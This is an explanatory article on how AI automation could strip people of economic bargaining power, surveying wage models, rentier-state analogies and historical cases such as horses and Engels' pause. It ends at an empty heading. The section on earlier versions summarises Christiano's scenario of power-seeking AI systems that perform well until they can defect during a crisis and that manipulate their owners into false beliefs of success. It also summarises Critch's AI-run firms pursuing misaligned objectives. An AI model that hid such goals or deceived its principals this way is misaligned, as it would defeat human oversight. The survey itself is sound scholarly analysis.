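# Economic disempowerment: how AI could remove human bargaining power over the economy

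## Why would people lose control of the economy if it stopped needing their work?

Economic disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources and steer the economy. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to the possibility that machines learn to do nearly all the work people are now paid to do, the economy stops needing people, and they lose whatever control over it their work gave them. Several writers had described parts of this before Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) combined them in *Gradual Disempowerment* into one argument about the economy, the state and culture.

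Buying a cup of coffee is a simple example of the economic part. The barista, farmers and drivers who supply the coffee don't need to care about the buyer, because they work for money. The buyer usually has money to pay them because the buyer's own work is useful to other strangers.

People's usefulness as workers also gives them bargaining power. They can get better terms because the other side would lose something if they withdrew their work. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call work most people's "primary bargaining chip" and credit it with higher wages and the 40-hour week.

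### The economic argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Economies at present serve people fairly well, and they do so through two channels. Explicit alignment consists of deliberate acts, such as strikes and boycotts. Implicit alignment needs no such intention: an economy that runs on people's work and spending has to keep them fed, trained and willing.
2. Both channels depend on human labor and thinking. A strike hurts only an employer who cannot get the work done otherwise, and a boycott hurts only if the boycotters have money to withhold.
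3. AI can replace human labor and thinking across the board, which no earlier machine could do.
4. Firms and states that resist the replacement lose to those that do not.
5. So human influence over the economy shrinks, whether or not anyone wants it to.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the conclusion but finds the first premise too generous. Dictators have often ruled badly over populations whose work they needed. They had to keep people alive, productive and able to fight, but could otherwise do much as they liked. If so, dependence on human work limits how badly a society treats its members but guarantees them little more. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this limit is hard to observe, because no society has yet gone without it. This is a real weakness in the evidence and the reason so much of the debate relies on analogies.

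For the third premise, Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, offers a compact reason. Industrial machines took over manual tasks at which people were never especially good, and people moved up to work that called for intelligence. AI competes with them there, and Carvalho suspects that the ladder has no higher rungs. (What would happen to wages is a separate question, on which economists' models disagree.)

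The fourth premise rests on four pressures towards adoption. The first is competition, since a firm that pays people for what a rival's software does more cheaply will lose customers to the rival. The second is the ease of copying software, which intensifies this competition. A person takes some twenty years to raise and longer to train, whereas a company with one capable AI system can run as many copies as its computing capacity allows. Third, employers have legal duties to workers that they do not have to software, such as limiting hours and protecting against dismissal. Finally, students and employers who expect machines to overtake a skill stop paying to learn or teach it, which helps make the expectation come true. Carvalho takes this last pressure furthest. Most forecasts assume human ability stays fixed and estimate when machines will pass it, but people who invest less in learning,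 and who see fewer others succeed by it, could become less productive in absolute terms.

Policy could relieve some of these pressures more easily than others. A legislature could shift taxes from wages to software, for instance, and Mowshowitz points out that high income taxes now put the burden on wages. Competition between countries is much harder to relieve because no legislature governs all of them. Mowshowitz adds that governments are less likely to agree to hold back the use of AI than to pause its development. Firms that profit from automation can also spend some of that profit lobbying against limits, which makes automation harder to slow through politics.

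This could lead to relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if total income grew from 100 to 1,000 while people's income grew from 100 to 200, people would be twice as rich but would direct only a fifth of all spending, down from all of it. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs.

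David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, described the further step from the first outcome to the second in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He expects the early phase to look good for the average person, perhaps for a long time, with services cheap and plentiful. The frightening phase comes once the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, maybe land or energy, becomes scarce again. The acre that supports one family then has a far more productive use, and the cost of keeping people alive can exceed their incomes. His precedent is the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections when industry arrived, but mostly missed out on the new wealth and, by his account, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

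The precedent of the aristocrats fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment, because they did not starve and the rest of the country gained. The scarcity argument also has a gap, since a family that owned its acre outright would profit from the rising price. The people in danger are those who own nothing scarce, or whose title to it no longer holds. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting a small rent forever, but he claims that they would be very exposed.

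### Earlier versions, and whether they need AI with bad goals

The idea that people could lose control slowly, with no moment when everyone can see that things have gone wrong, owes much to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their effective control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it searches over huge numbers of strategies for whatever scores well. In Christiano's scenario, companies pursue profit as a stand-in for value to customers until profit comes mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever more profitable firms and try to use the proceeds to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate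 them into believing that they have succeeded. People do get richer for a while, and states that try to slow these changes fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's account is more violent. Training rewards good performance, so a system that seeks influence for its own sake has reason to perform well until it no longer needs to. Such systems could spread through the economy by being useful, then stop cooperating during a war or another crisis, when people could not recover from many automated systems failing at once.

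Christiano presents both halves as consequences of failing at intent alignment (building AI that tries to do what its operators want). Both therefore require AI with bad goals, though in different senses. The slow half requires only systems that pursue a crude measure of what people care about, while the violent half requires systems that seek power.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) moved attention from the goals of AI systems to the competition between the firms that use them. In Critch's story, companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and those that automate furthest make deals fastest. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a group of companies that can keep operating without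 outside input. Workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case for harm, since harm under competition law depends on whether consumers are worse off. Much later, the web uses up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells the story two more times, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that adapt instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way. He takes this to show that the competitive pressure to produce drives the outcome, whichever company or AI system carries out each step. Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA* and add that once automated firms produce for and buy from one another in a closed loop, they no longer need people as workers or customers, so neither need gives them a reason to protect human well-being. This answers the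 common objection that an economy must serve people because somebody has to buy the output, since other firms can be the buyers.

It is less clear why the owners would stop benefiting. A company whose AI manager faithfully served its shareholders would join the same web and make the same deals, and it could still pay them the proceeds. Critch's companies do not do this because their real objectives are opaque products of training, which he describes as misaligned with human well-being. The production web story therefore also involves bad goals, though they belong to firms as much as to any single AI system. The story could work without such goals. Boards under pressure from faster rivals might consult their automated managers less and less, each reduction making sense given what other boards were doing, until the companies drifted away from what any board wanted.

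*Gradual Disempowerment* does not require AI systems to be misaligned, disobey instructions or collude against people, as Mowshowitz stresses. He thinks its argument does need one unstated premise, that owners will let AI systems act more and more on their own because owners who insist on supervising will lose to those who do not. He reads the economist Tyler Cowen as rejecting this premise on the grounds that people will own the systems and therefore control them. If Cowen is right, the argument still shows that people who live by their work could lose out to people who own machines, but not that humanity as a whole loses control.

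### Did states extend rights because they needed people?

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, which need their people as taxpayers and soldiers. In the interview, Duvenaud says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies, and that competition between countries spread these practices.

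The historical sociologist Charles Tilly laid much of the groundwork for this argument. In his account of European history, rulers who wanted to fight wars had to extract the means from the populations they controlled and encourage the growth of capital among people who could help them borrow. In doing so, they built national states without intending to. Tilly's *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* begins with the French Republic in 1793, which was at war with Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain and others, and was calling for a larger military after a heavy defeat at Neerwinden. A government in that position needs many people to cooperate. Carvalho gives a small-scale example of the reverse, where a group is no longer needed. The samurai lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat the best swordsmen in the world.

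Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue instead that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could have bought off the poor with money, but they could also have stopped paying once the danger passed. Extending the vote made the promise of redistribution believable because it changed who would make future decisions. Carvalho similarly argues that advanced economies built the welfare state to stave off socialist revolution.

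People often treat these two explanations as one, but AI affects them differently. If governments granted rights because they needed workers and taxpayers, automating the economy removes that reason. But if they did so because crowds could overthrow them, people would still pose that threat after offices and factories were automated, and would have more free time. The threat disappears only when machines can also do the work of police and soldiers. Duvenaud likewise expects millions of unemployed citizens with time for activism to look so dangerous to governments that they restrict civil liberties.

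Some historians of representation reject the standard view that rulers short of resources had to concede representation to the subjects who held them. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis found that representative institutions foundered where rulers were originally weak and subjects bargained from strength. She emphasizes the ruler's power to compel. She studies how these institutions began, long before the mass vote, so her work does not refute Acemoglu and Robinson. But if she is right, strong bargaining power did not produce representation by itself, which makes it harder to infer that people who lose their bargaining power must also lose their representation.

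### The oil analogy

No state has yet lived on income from AI, so *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its case on rentier states. These states get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people's work.

Drago and Laine begin with two reasons powerful organizations have to look after ordinary people: people bring in money, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power. A government that lives on taxes earns a return on schools, roads and honest courts because they make its citizens more productive. Technology companies offer their engineers perks such as free laundry for much the same reason. A government that lives on oil earns no such return, so it needs to spend only what it takes to extract and export the oil. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies,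 a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI income will resemble oil income because it takes immense capital to obtain, a few companies and states will control it, and it does not depend on a productive population. They conclude that governments and firms that live on AI income will stop investing in people.

According to *The Intelligence Curse*, the curse is taking hold when taxes on AI companies approach the share of state revenue that oil supplies in oil states, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of average government revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one oil brings, because oil states still need human officials and soldiers, and because oil runs out, which gives those states a reason to develop other industries.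 They also argue that even if parents always want human teachers, a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no incentive to fund the schools.

The record of oil states is much more mixed than the analogy requires. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of minerals and where nearly three-quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war and authoritarian rule. They also take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country was desperately poor in the 1970s, stayed under one autocrat for decades, and later earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971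 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which repeats the rentier-state argument, lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but the fall in child deaths there makes that very hard to believe.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers build a welfare state if they fear an uprising and keep the money if they feel safe. Drago and Laine reply that rulers still have an incentive to neglect people, that a regime can withdraw what it conceded under threat, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt hopeless. For Acemoglu and Robinson, the vote solved the problem of regimes withdrawing their concessions. A democracy has given up at least some of the power to do so, which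 Oman's rulers never gave up.

Norway was a stable democracy with a capable, mostly honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and the country ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. They take this to mean that good institutions can break the resource curse but that few countries have them. Norway is less reassuring than it looks, though, because its government has always needed its people's work. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil brings in 30% of the state's revenue, and much of the other 70% comes from Norwegians at work.

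Other scholars doubt that there is much of a resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century on, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. On this view, countries that look cursed often had bad governments to begin with. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and did find harm to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments of oil countries had taken over profits that used to go to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends heavily on who collects the income. AI profits go first to private companies, so a government could live on them only to the extent that it taxed them.

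Retired people are an awkward case for this argument because they show that a group can keep political power without producing anything. They do little paid work, and many live largely on other people's taxes, yet politicians are famously afraid of them. Mowshowitz does not think the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax, all of whom could vote if they were adult citizens.

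But pensioners hold that power inside a society where most other adults work. Those workers have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and could strike or vote a government out if it abolished pensions. The police and soldiers a government would need to enforce that decision expect pensions too. Under full automation, in which AI and robots can do every task that people now do for pay, none of these people would have any labor to withhold. Their remaining protections would be the vote, the law and their property. The example of pensioners shows that these can protect people who do not work, but not whether they would still do so if nobody worked.

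## What would happen to wages if AI could do all human work?

People could still work under full automation, but the amount they could earn would change. People often confuse three predictions: that wages will fall, that the labor share (the fraction of income paid as wages and benefits) will fall, and that people will become poor.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of that in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 and wages to 90. Wages have grown by half, but the labor share has dropped from 60% to 9%. A falling labor share can therefore bring relative disempowerment even while wages rise. Whether anyone is poor depends on who receives the other 910 of output. Absolute disempowerment requires wages too low to live on and no other income to make up for them.

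In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers labor's share of it. Total wages are the product of the two, so theory alone does not settle whether they would rise or fall.

AI's effect on wages depends largely on how easily it can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and infinite when one can always replace the other at the same rate. In the main calibration of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labor share, the part of total income that goes to workers, once the elasticity passes 1, but it lowers wages only once the elasticity passes about 3. Between those values, wages rise while the labor share falls.

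### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but ranks far above adding up numbers. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as technology improves. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one limits output.

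Automating more tasks affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But it also crowds workers into fewer such tasks, which lowers their pay. The productivity gain is larger at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it. Investment pushes wages up, because adding machines to the automated tasks makes human work relatively scarcer. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates compared with how fast automation advances.

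Labor stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. With ten units of capital for every unit of labor, that happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that point, a unit of labor earns only as much as a unit of capital. In one example with this much capital, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. Even workers whose tasks can't be automated lose out, because everyone else is now competing for those tasks.

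Whether wages can keep rising depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever as long as capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. With the parameters in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formula implies that wages keep growing if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. In their business-as-usual scenario, that share shrinks by 1% a year and wages grow by about 2%.

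If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse before they do. Saving more cannot prevent this. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end. If it takes five, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover around year nine, once capital has caught up, so a wage collapse would not prove that all human work had been automated.

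Korinek and Suh answer the common objection that technology creates new jobs by arguing that those jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, and reading and judging the result. They are more hopeful about jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible.

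Nottingham writes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is modeled on the 20-year scenario. Nottingham hoped that people could stay ahead by taking on ever more complex work, but came to see that the more people earn, the more firms gain by automating what they do. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out this incentive, since automation in it advances at a preset speed.

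Their estimate of how low wages end up is less reliable than their explanation of why wages start to fall. Trammell objects that the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of which parameter to hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people. Other equally defensible choices could give almost any wage.

### Paying people for the compute they save

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that machines can do all work, but finds a better outcome for workers. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, though doing so may still waste compute.

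He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists, can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows. As compute grows, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

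Once AI can do all human work, hiring a worker for a bottleneck job is worth as much as the compute it saves. If an AI system would need 50 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, employing the accountant for that hour frees those 50 units for other uses, and competition between employers raises the accountant's hourly wage to the value of that compute. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI, since firms would otherwise automate those jobs too. Wages stay positive but stop growing with the economy.

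This puts a ceiling on the labor share:

labor share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Here H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and Q is the compute that machines provide. If replacing each of 8 billion people takes 10^16 operations per second, the low end of the estimates Restrepo cites for a human brain, then H is 8 × 10^25. Labor's share is at most about 44% if machines provide 10^26, and at most 0.8% if they provide 10^28.

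Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21, so capacity would have to grow a hundred-thousandfold just to reach the 44% case. With his high estimate for the brain, 10^18, it would have to grow another hundredfold. The ceiling is little help in predicting the next few years, but it keeps falling as long as compute grows.

Total wages nevertheless do not fall below their pre-AGI level in this model. Restrepo imagines a representative 1% of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they would produce exactly as people did before and earn their old wages. If they earned less outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, but in the model, competitive markets have already made any such gains. So workers outside must earn at least their old wages on average, though some may earn less.

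In their published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, whereas today's workers already have computers and would be moving from partial to full automation. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute and labor are the only inputs that matter, citing rare earth minerals as a counterexample. Restrepo concedes that people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for any other scarce resource, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

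The zone would also need tools. Trammell shows that wages can fall towards zero even if nothing is in fixed supply, because investors move capital out of equipment for human workers and into machines that need no workers. A farmer who is as skilled as ever may still lose income if nobody will finance a tractor at a price the farm can afford.

Restrepo assumes that workers receive their marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds. Thompson and colleagues also object that AI company owners with overwhelming political power might change the rules so that workers receive less. This is a serious gap if the question is whether people keep any power, because Restrepo's model assumes the competitive markets that would protect them.

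*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the premise that AI will remove every bottleneck. It argues that people will still have to verify what AI agents do, and that deploying agents faster than people can check them produces output that looks useful but damages the economy. The need for human checking would keep human work valuable as long as AI systems could not reliably check one another.

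Workers' pay during the transition to full automation also depends on what limits its pace. If the limit is compute, Restrepo expects total wages to rise smoothly as people gradually move between tasks. If progress depends instead on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay. Those with the last skills that AI lacks would earn a large premium until they suddenly lost it.

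### When land is scarce

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his case on inputs that nobody can make more of. He uses a standard equation for output, called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital and W is land. AGI counts as labor because it can do whatever workers do. The wage equals labor's marginal product, which is a × Y / L.

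With exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the wage falls to about 6% of its old level if AI multiplies labor by 1,000 and everything else stays the same. Barnett thinks a milder version of this could happen early on, since chips are much easier to multiply than railroads. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls by only about half (1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.5), and doubling productivity (A) would restore it.

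This effect is weak. With these exponents, labor and capital would have to grow ten-billionfold, with no improvement in technology, to cut wages by 90%. Barnett's long-run case therefore depends on innovation running out. He argues that it must, because growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He accepts that wages could rise for many years before then.

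Once innovation slows, nothing in the model stops wages from falling below the subsistence wage, the pay that just keeps a worker alive. In earlier centuries, wages could not stay below this level for long, because workers who could not afford food died and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. AI workers need electricity instead of food, so their numbers could keep growing at wages that would starve a person. Korinek and Suh find that workers lose out much sooner when production depends on an input in fixed supply. When that input receives 10% of output in their model, wages peak after about ten years, even though people never run out of tasks.

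In the same example, low wages need not mean poverty, because people can also earn income from land. If output starts at 100, with 60 going to wages and 10 to landowners, then after labor and capital grow a thousandfold, human wages total 30 and landowners receive about 5,000. Anyone who owned even a little of the land would be far richer than before, but people without land would have lost half their income.

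Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though these figures are not outputs of the model. He is still broadly optimistic about welfare, since people could live on investments, government support and charity. A host of a podcast published by Empiricrafting came to a nearly opposite conclusion about wages when discussing a similar kind of model in Restrepo's paper. The host put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today at about 70%.

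### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Many economists reply that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that whoever gives up least by doing a task should do it. Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example in which a unit of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it should do the engineering and leave the appointment to the human.

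Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, makes a stronger case because he also explains why the pay might be good. He thinks Barnett is wrong to treat AI as a perfect substitute for people. If it were, AI could replace people at the same rate in every task, so a system that could do the work of ten programmers could also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without a college education are far from perfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of just under 2. As long as AI's advantage varies from task to task, each person produces more when there is more AI, because people and AI can specialize. AI should also bring better technology and more capital for people to work with, and its owners will spend some of their new income on things that people make.

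Tabarrok admits that this is "not a mathematical deduction", because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. He would worry most about fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence, which could take many jobs without adding much to technological progress or to incomes.

Barnett replies that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a living wage. Smith's figures can show this. The AI doctor does five times as much as the human one, so an hour of the human's work saves a fifth of a unit of compute. At $2,000 a unit, replacing that hour costs $400. If compute became so plentiful that a unit cost $50, replacing it would cost $10, and patients would pay a human more than that only if they preferred one, even if the doctor still had a comparative advantage in medicine.

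Smith expects the value of compute to keep rising instead, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it. That could happen, but comparative advantage does not ensure it. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute settles at a constant level. Smith also says his optimism depends on limits that apply to AI and not to people. He favors laws to restrict how much energy and land AI can use, because if data centers could outbid people for them, people might be unable to afford food.

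Comparative advantage also wouldn't leave any essential task to humans alone. Restrepo compares AI to a very large country trading with a small one. The small country may specialize in one good, but it can't make enough of it for the large country, so the large country makes that good too, and its costs set the price. If AI left all farming to people, the food supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and food prices would rise until AI started farming too. Human farmers could keep working, but a strike by them would no longer threaten the food supply. Even if Tabarrok is right about wages, people could keep their jobs but lose their bargaining power.

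Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show how workers can keep their jobs while their pay falls. In their example, 14 people work as coders, writers or coordinators, who help the others work together. Teams that combine these skills can compete with an AI that is better than the average person. When AI only matches the average person, all 14 keep their jobs, but the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, where running one copy of the AI costs 1. Their pay falls because anyone can copy the AI, so their skills are no longer scarce. Once AI is better than every human at both coding and writing, the specialists earn 0.39. Firms' products also become much cheaper, so the workers' purchasing power falls by less than their pay. Imas and colleagues find that human specialists still have a role when AI has only just become superhuman at everything, including coordination, but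 they do not model what happens as it improves further.

### When minds can be copied

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes an extreme version of the copying problem, in which engineers can scan a human brain and run it on a computer. These emulated people, or "ems", have human personalities and skills, but a firm can train one and make a million copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. In the book, about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs are enough to bring almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost.

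In Hanson's scenario, the share of income paid as wages rises because ems (brain emulations) are workers who receive wages. The share paid to biological humans falls to nothing, because wages fall to the cost of running an em, which is too little for a human to live on. A high labor share would therefore not help humans if most of the labor were digital.

Humans live instead on what they own. The em economy may double every few weeks, so humans' investments grow very quickly, and Hanson told MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, that humans as a whole would be rich. Their share of the world's wealth still shrinks, which is relative disempowerment. A reviewer on Econlib (2016) found it bizarre that the book calls humans marginalized when most enjoy a comfortable retirement. Hanson expects ems to leave humans their property for much the same reasons that people today rarely rob retirees,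 and he advises anyone who wants to survive in such a world to own something besides their ability to earn a wage.

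## What do horses, the Industrial Revolution and recent data show?

Models of wages disagree largely because they start from different assumptions about how completely machines will replace people. In one historical case of nearly complete replacement, tractors first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses on farms. The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that people would lose their role as the most important factor of production in the same way.

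### Horses

The US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht, who rejects the comparison between workers and horses in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). By 1960, about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. Other counts put the peak in the 1910s and the fall from it at about 85%.

Before horse numbers fell, they rose for a long time during the age of canals and steam, when new machines and infrastructure mostly increased the demand for horses. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart, and people shipped far more goods once transport was that cheap. Railways destroyed long-distance coaching. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the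 stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine slowly ended this pattern. The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow a field but could not work between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could went on sale in 1924, and rubber tires later made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no draft animals.

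Horses lost their jobs because their work came to be worth less than their upkeep. Suppose a horse can plow one acre a day, and a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles of freight. Giving one acre to the horse frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If that freight earns $2 and the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer does better without the horse, even if the horse's comparative advantage is plowing. Tractors made feed cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But a horse still needed shelter, veterinary care and a lot of the farmer's time.

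The horse population is a poor guide to the future of the human population. Farmers bred horses only when they expected to profit from them, so lower demand meant fewer horses. If demand for human work fell, the effect would show up in pay and employment.

Tabarrok thinks his case for human wages never applied to horses, because engines beat them by roughly the same margin at everything they did. Horses were also less versatile than people and could not drive or own tractors. His first point is weaker than it looks, because horses could feed themselves from a pasture, produce their own replacements and follow a familiar road without a driver. Engines could do none of these things, yet horses still lost nearly all their work. Most of the work that remains, such as racing and pony rides, requires a horse.

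Albrecht argues that demand for human labor would disappear altogether only if no purchase paid a person at any point in its supply chain, including whoever cleans the factory. He thinks this unlikely because people spend the money that automation saves them on something else. As goods became cheaper in the US, spending moved to services, which now take about two-thirds of consumer spending and pay a larger share of their income to workers. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri in which rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, which suggests that people want more services as they get richer. He also cites experiments in which people valued a human-made artwork 44% more if others could not have it, compared with 21% for an AI-made one.

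Trammell then calculates a minimum labor share. If AI took over 85% of the economy, and at least 30% of the spending on the rest went to human labor, the labor share would be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. But the 15% and the 30% are assumptions, and Trammell expects both to shrink as AI produces more alternatives. If the labor share fell from 60% to 4.5%, output would have to grow more than thirteenfold for total wages to return to their original level.

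Full automation removes some of these advantages by definition. Versatility no longer helps if AI can do every task, and better tools help workers only if a person using them adds something that a machine using them does not. Buyers could still prefer humans for some work, such as live music, but work that survives only for that reason would give workers little bargaining power over the wider economy. People could also keep their property, their votes and their role as customers, none of which horses ever had, although customers would need income other than wages.

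### Engels' pause

Early industrial Britain is a closer comparison, since the workers were human and their pay seems to have grown much more slowly than their output. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. In his 2009 paper *Engels' Pause*, Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

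The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in the middle of this period (Krugman, 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*). In 1819 he told Parliament not to worry about its effect on workers. Two years later he wrote that replacing human labor with machinery was often very harmful to workers.

Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. New technology greatly increased the demand for factories, machines and housing in cities, so the owners of capital earned high profits, and the profit share of national income rose. Those profits paid for most of the new investment, because in Allen's model saving comes from people who own property. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the technology, and wages then grew along with productivity.

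Historians still dispute the wage data. Allen relied on an index by Charles Feinstein, while Gregory Clark based another on the pay of building workers and found much faster wage growth. Allen replied that much of the gap came from the prices Clark had used.

Nicholas Crafts raised a more basic objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). Workers compare their wages with the price of what they buy, such as bread and housing, while employers compare wages with the price of what they sell, such as cloth. If bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, living standards can stagnate even if employers spend the same share of their income on wages. Crafts found that this was roughly what happened and that the labor share changed little. If he is right, living standards grew slowly in this period, but not because machines shifted income from workers to owners.

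Even on Allen's account, the recovery depended on labor remaining scarce. Investment raised wages because new mills needed workers, and mill owners had to compete for them. The economist James Bessen has shown that power looms cut the labor needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and employment in the industry grew for decades. If the mills had been able to run without workers, further investment would have produced more cloth without raising wages. Cheaper food, trade unions and the extension of the vote may have helped workers too, but unions got much of their strength from employers' need for labor.

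The recovery is therefore reassuring about partial automation but not about full automation. It also took so long to start that, on Allen's figures, someone who began work in 1780 would probably have died before then.

### The falling labor share

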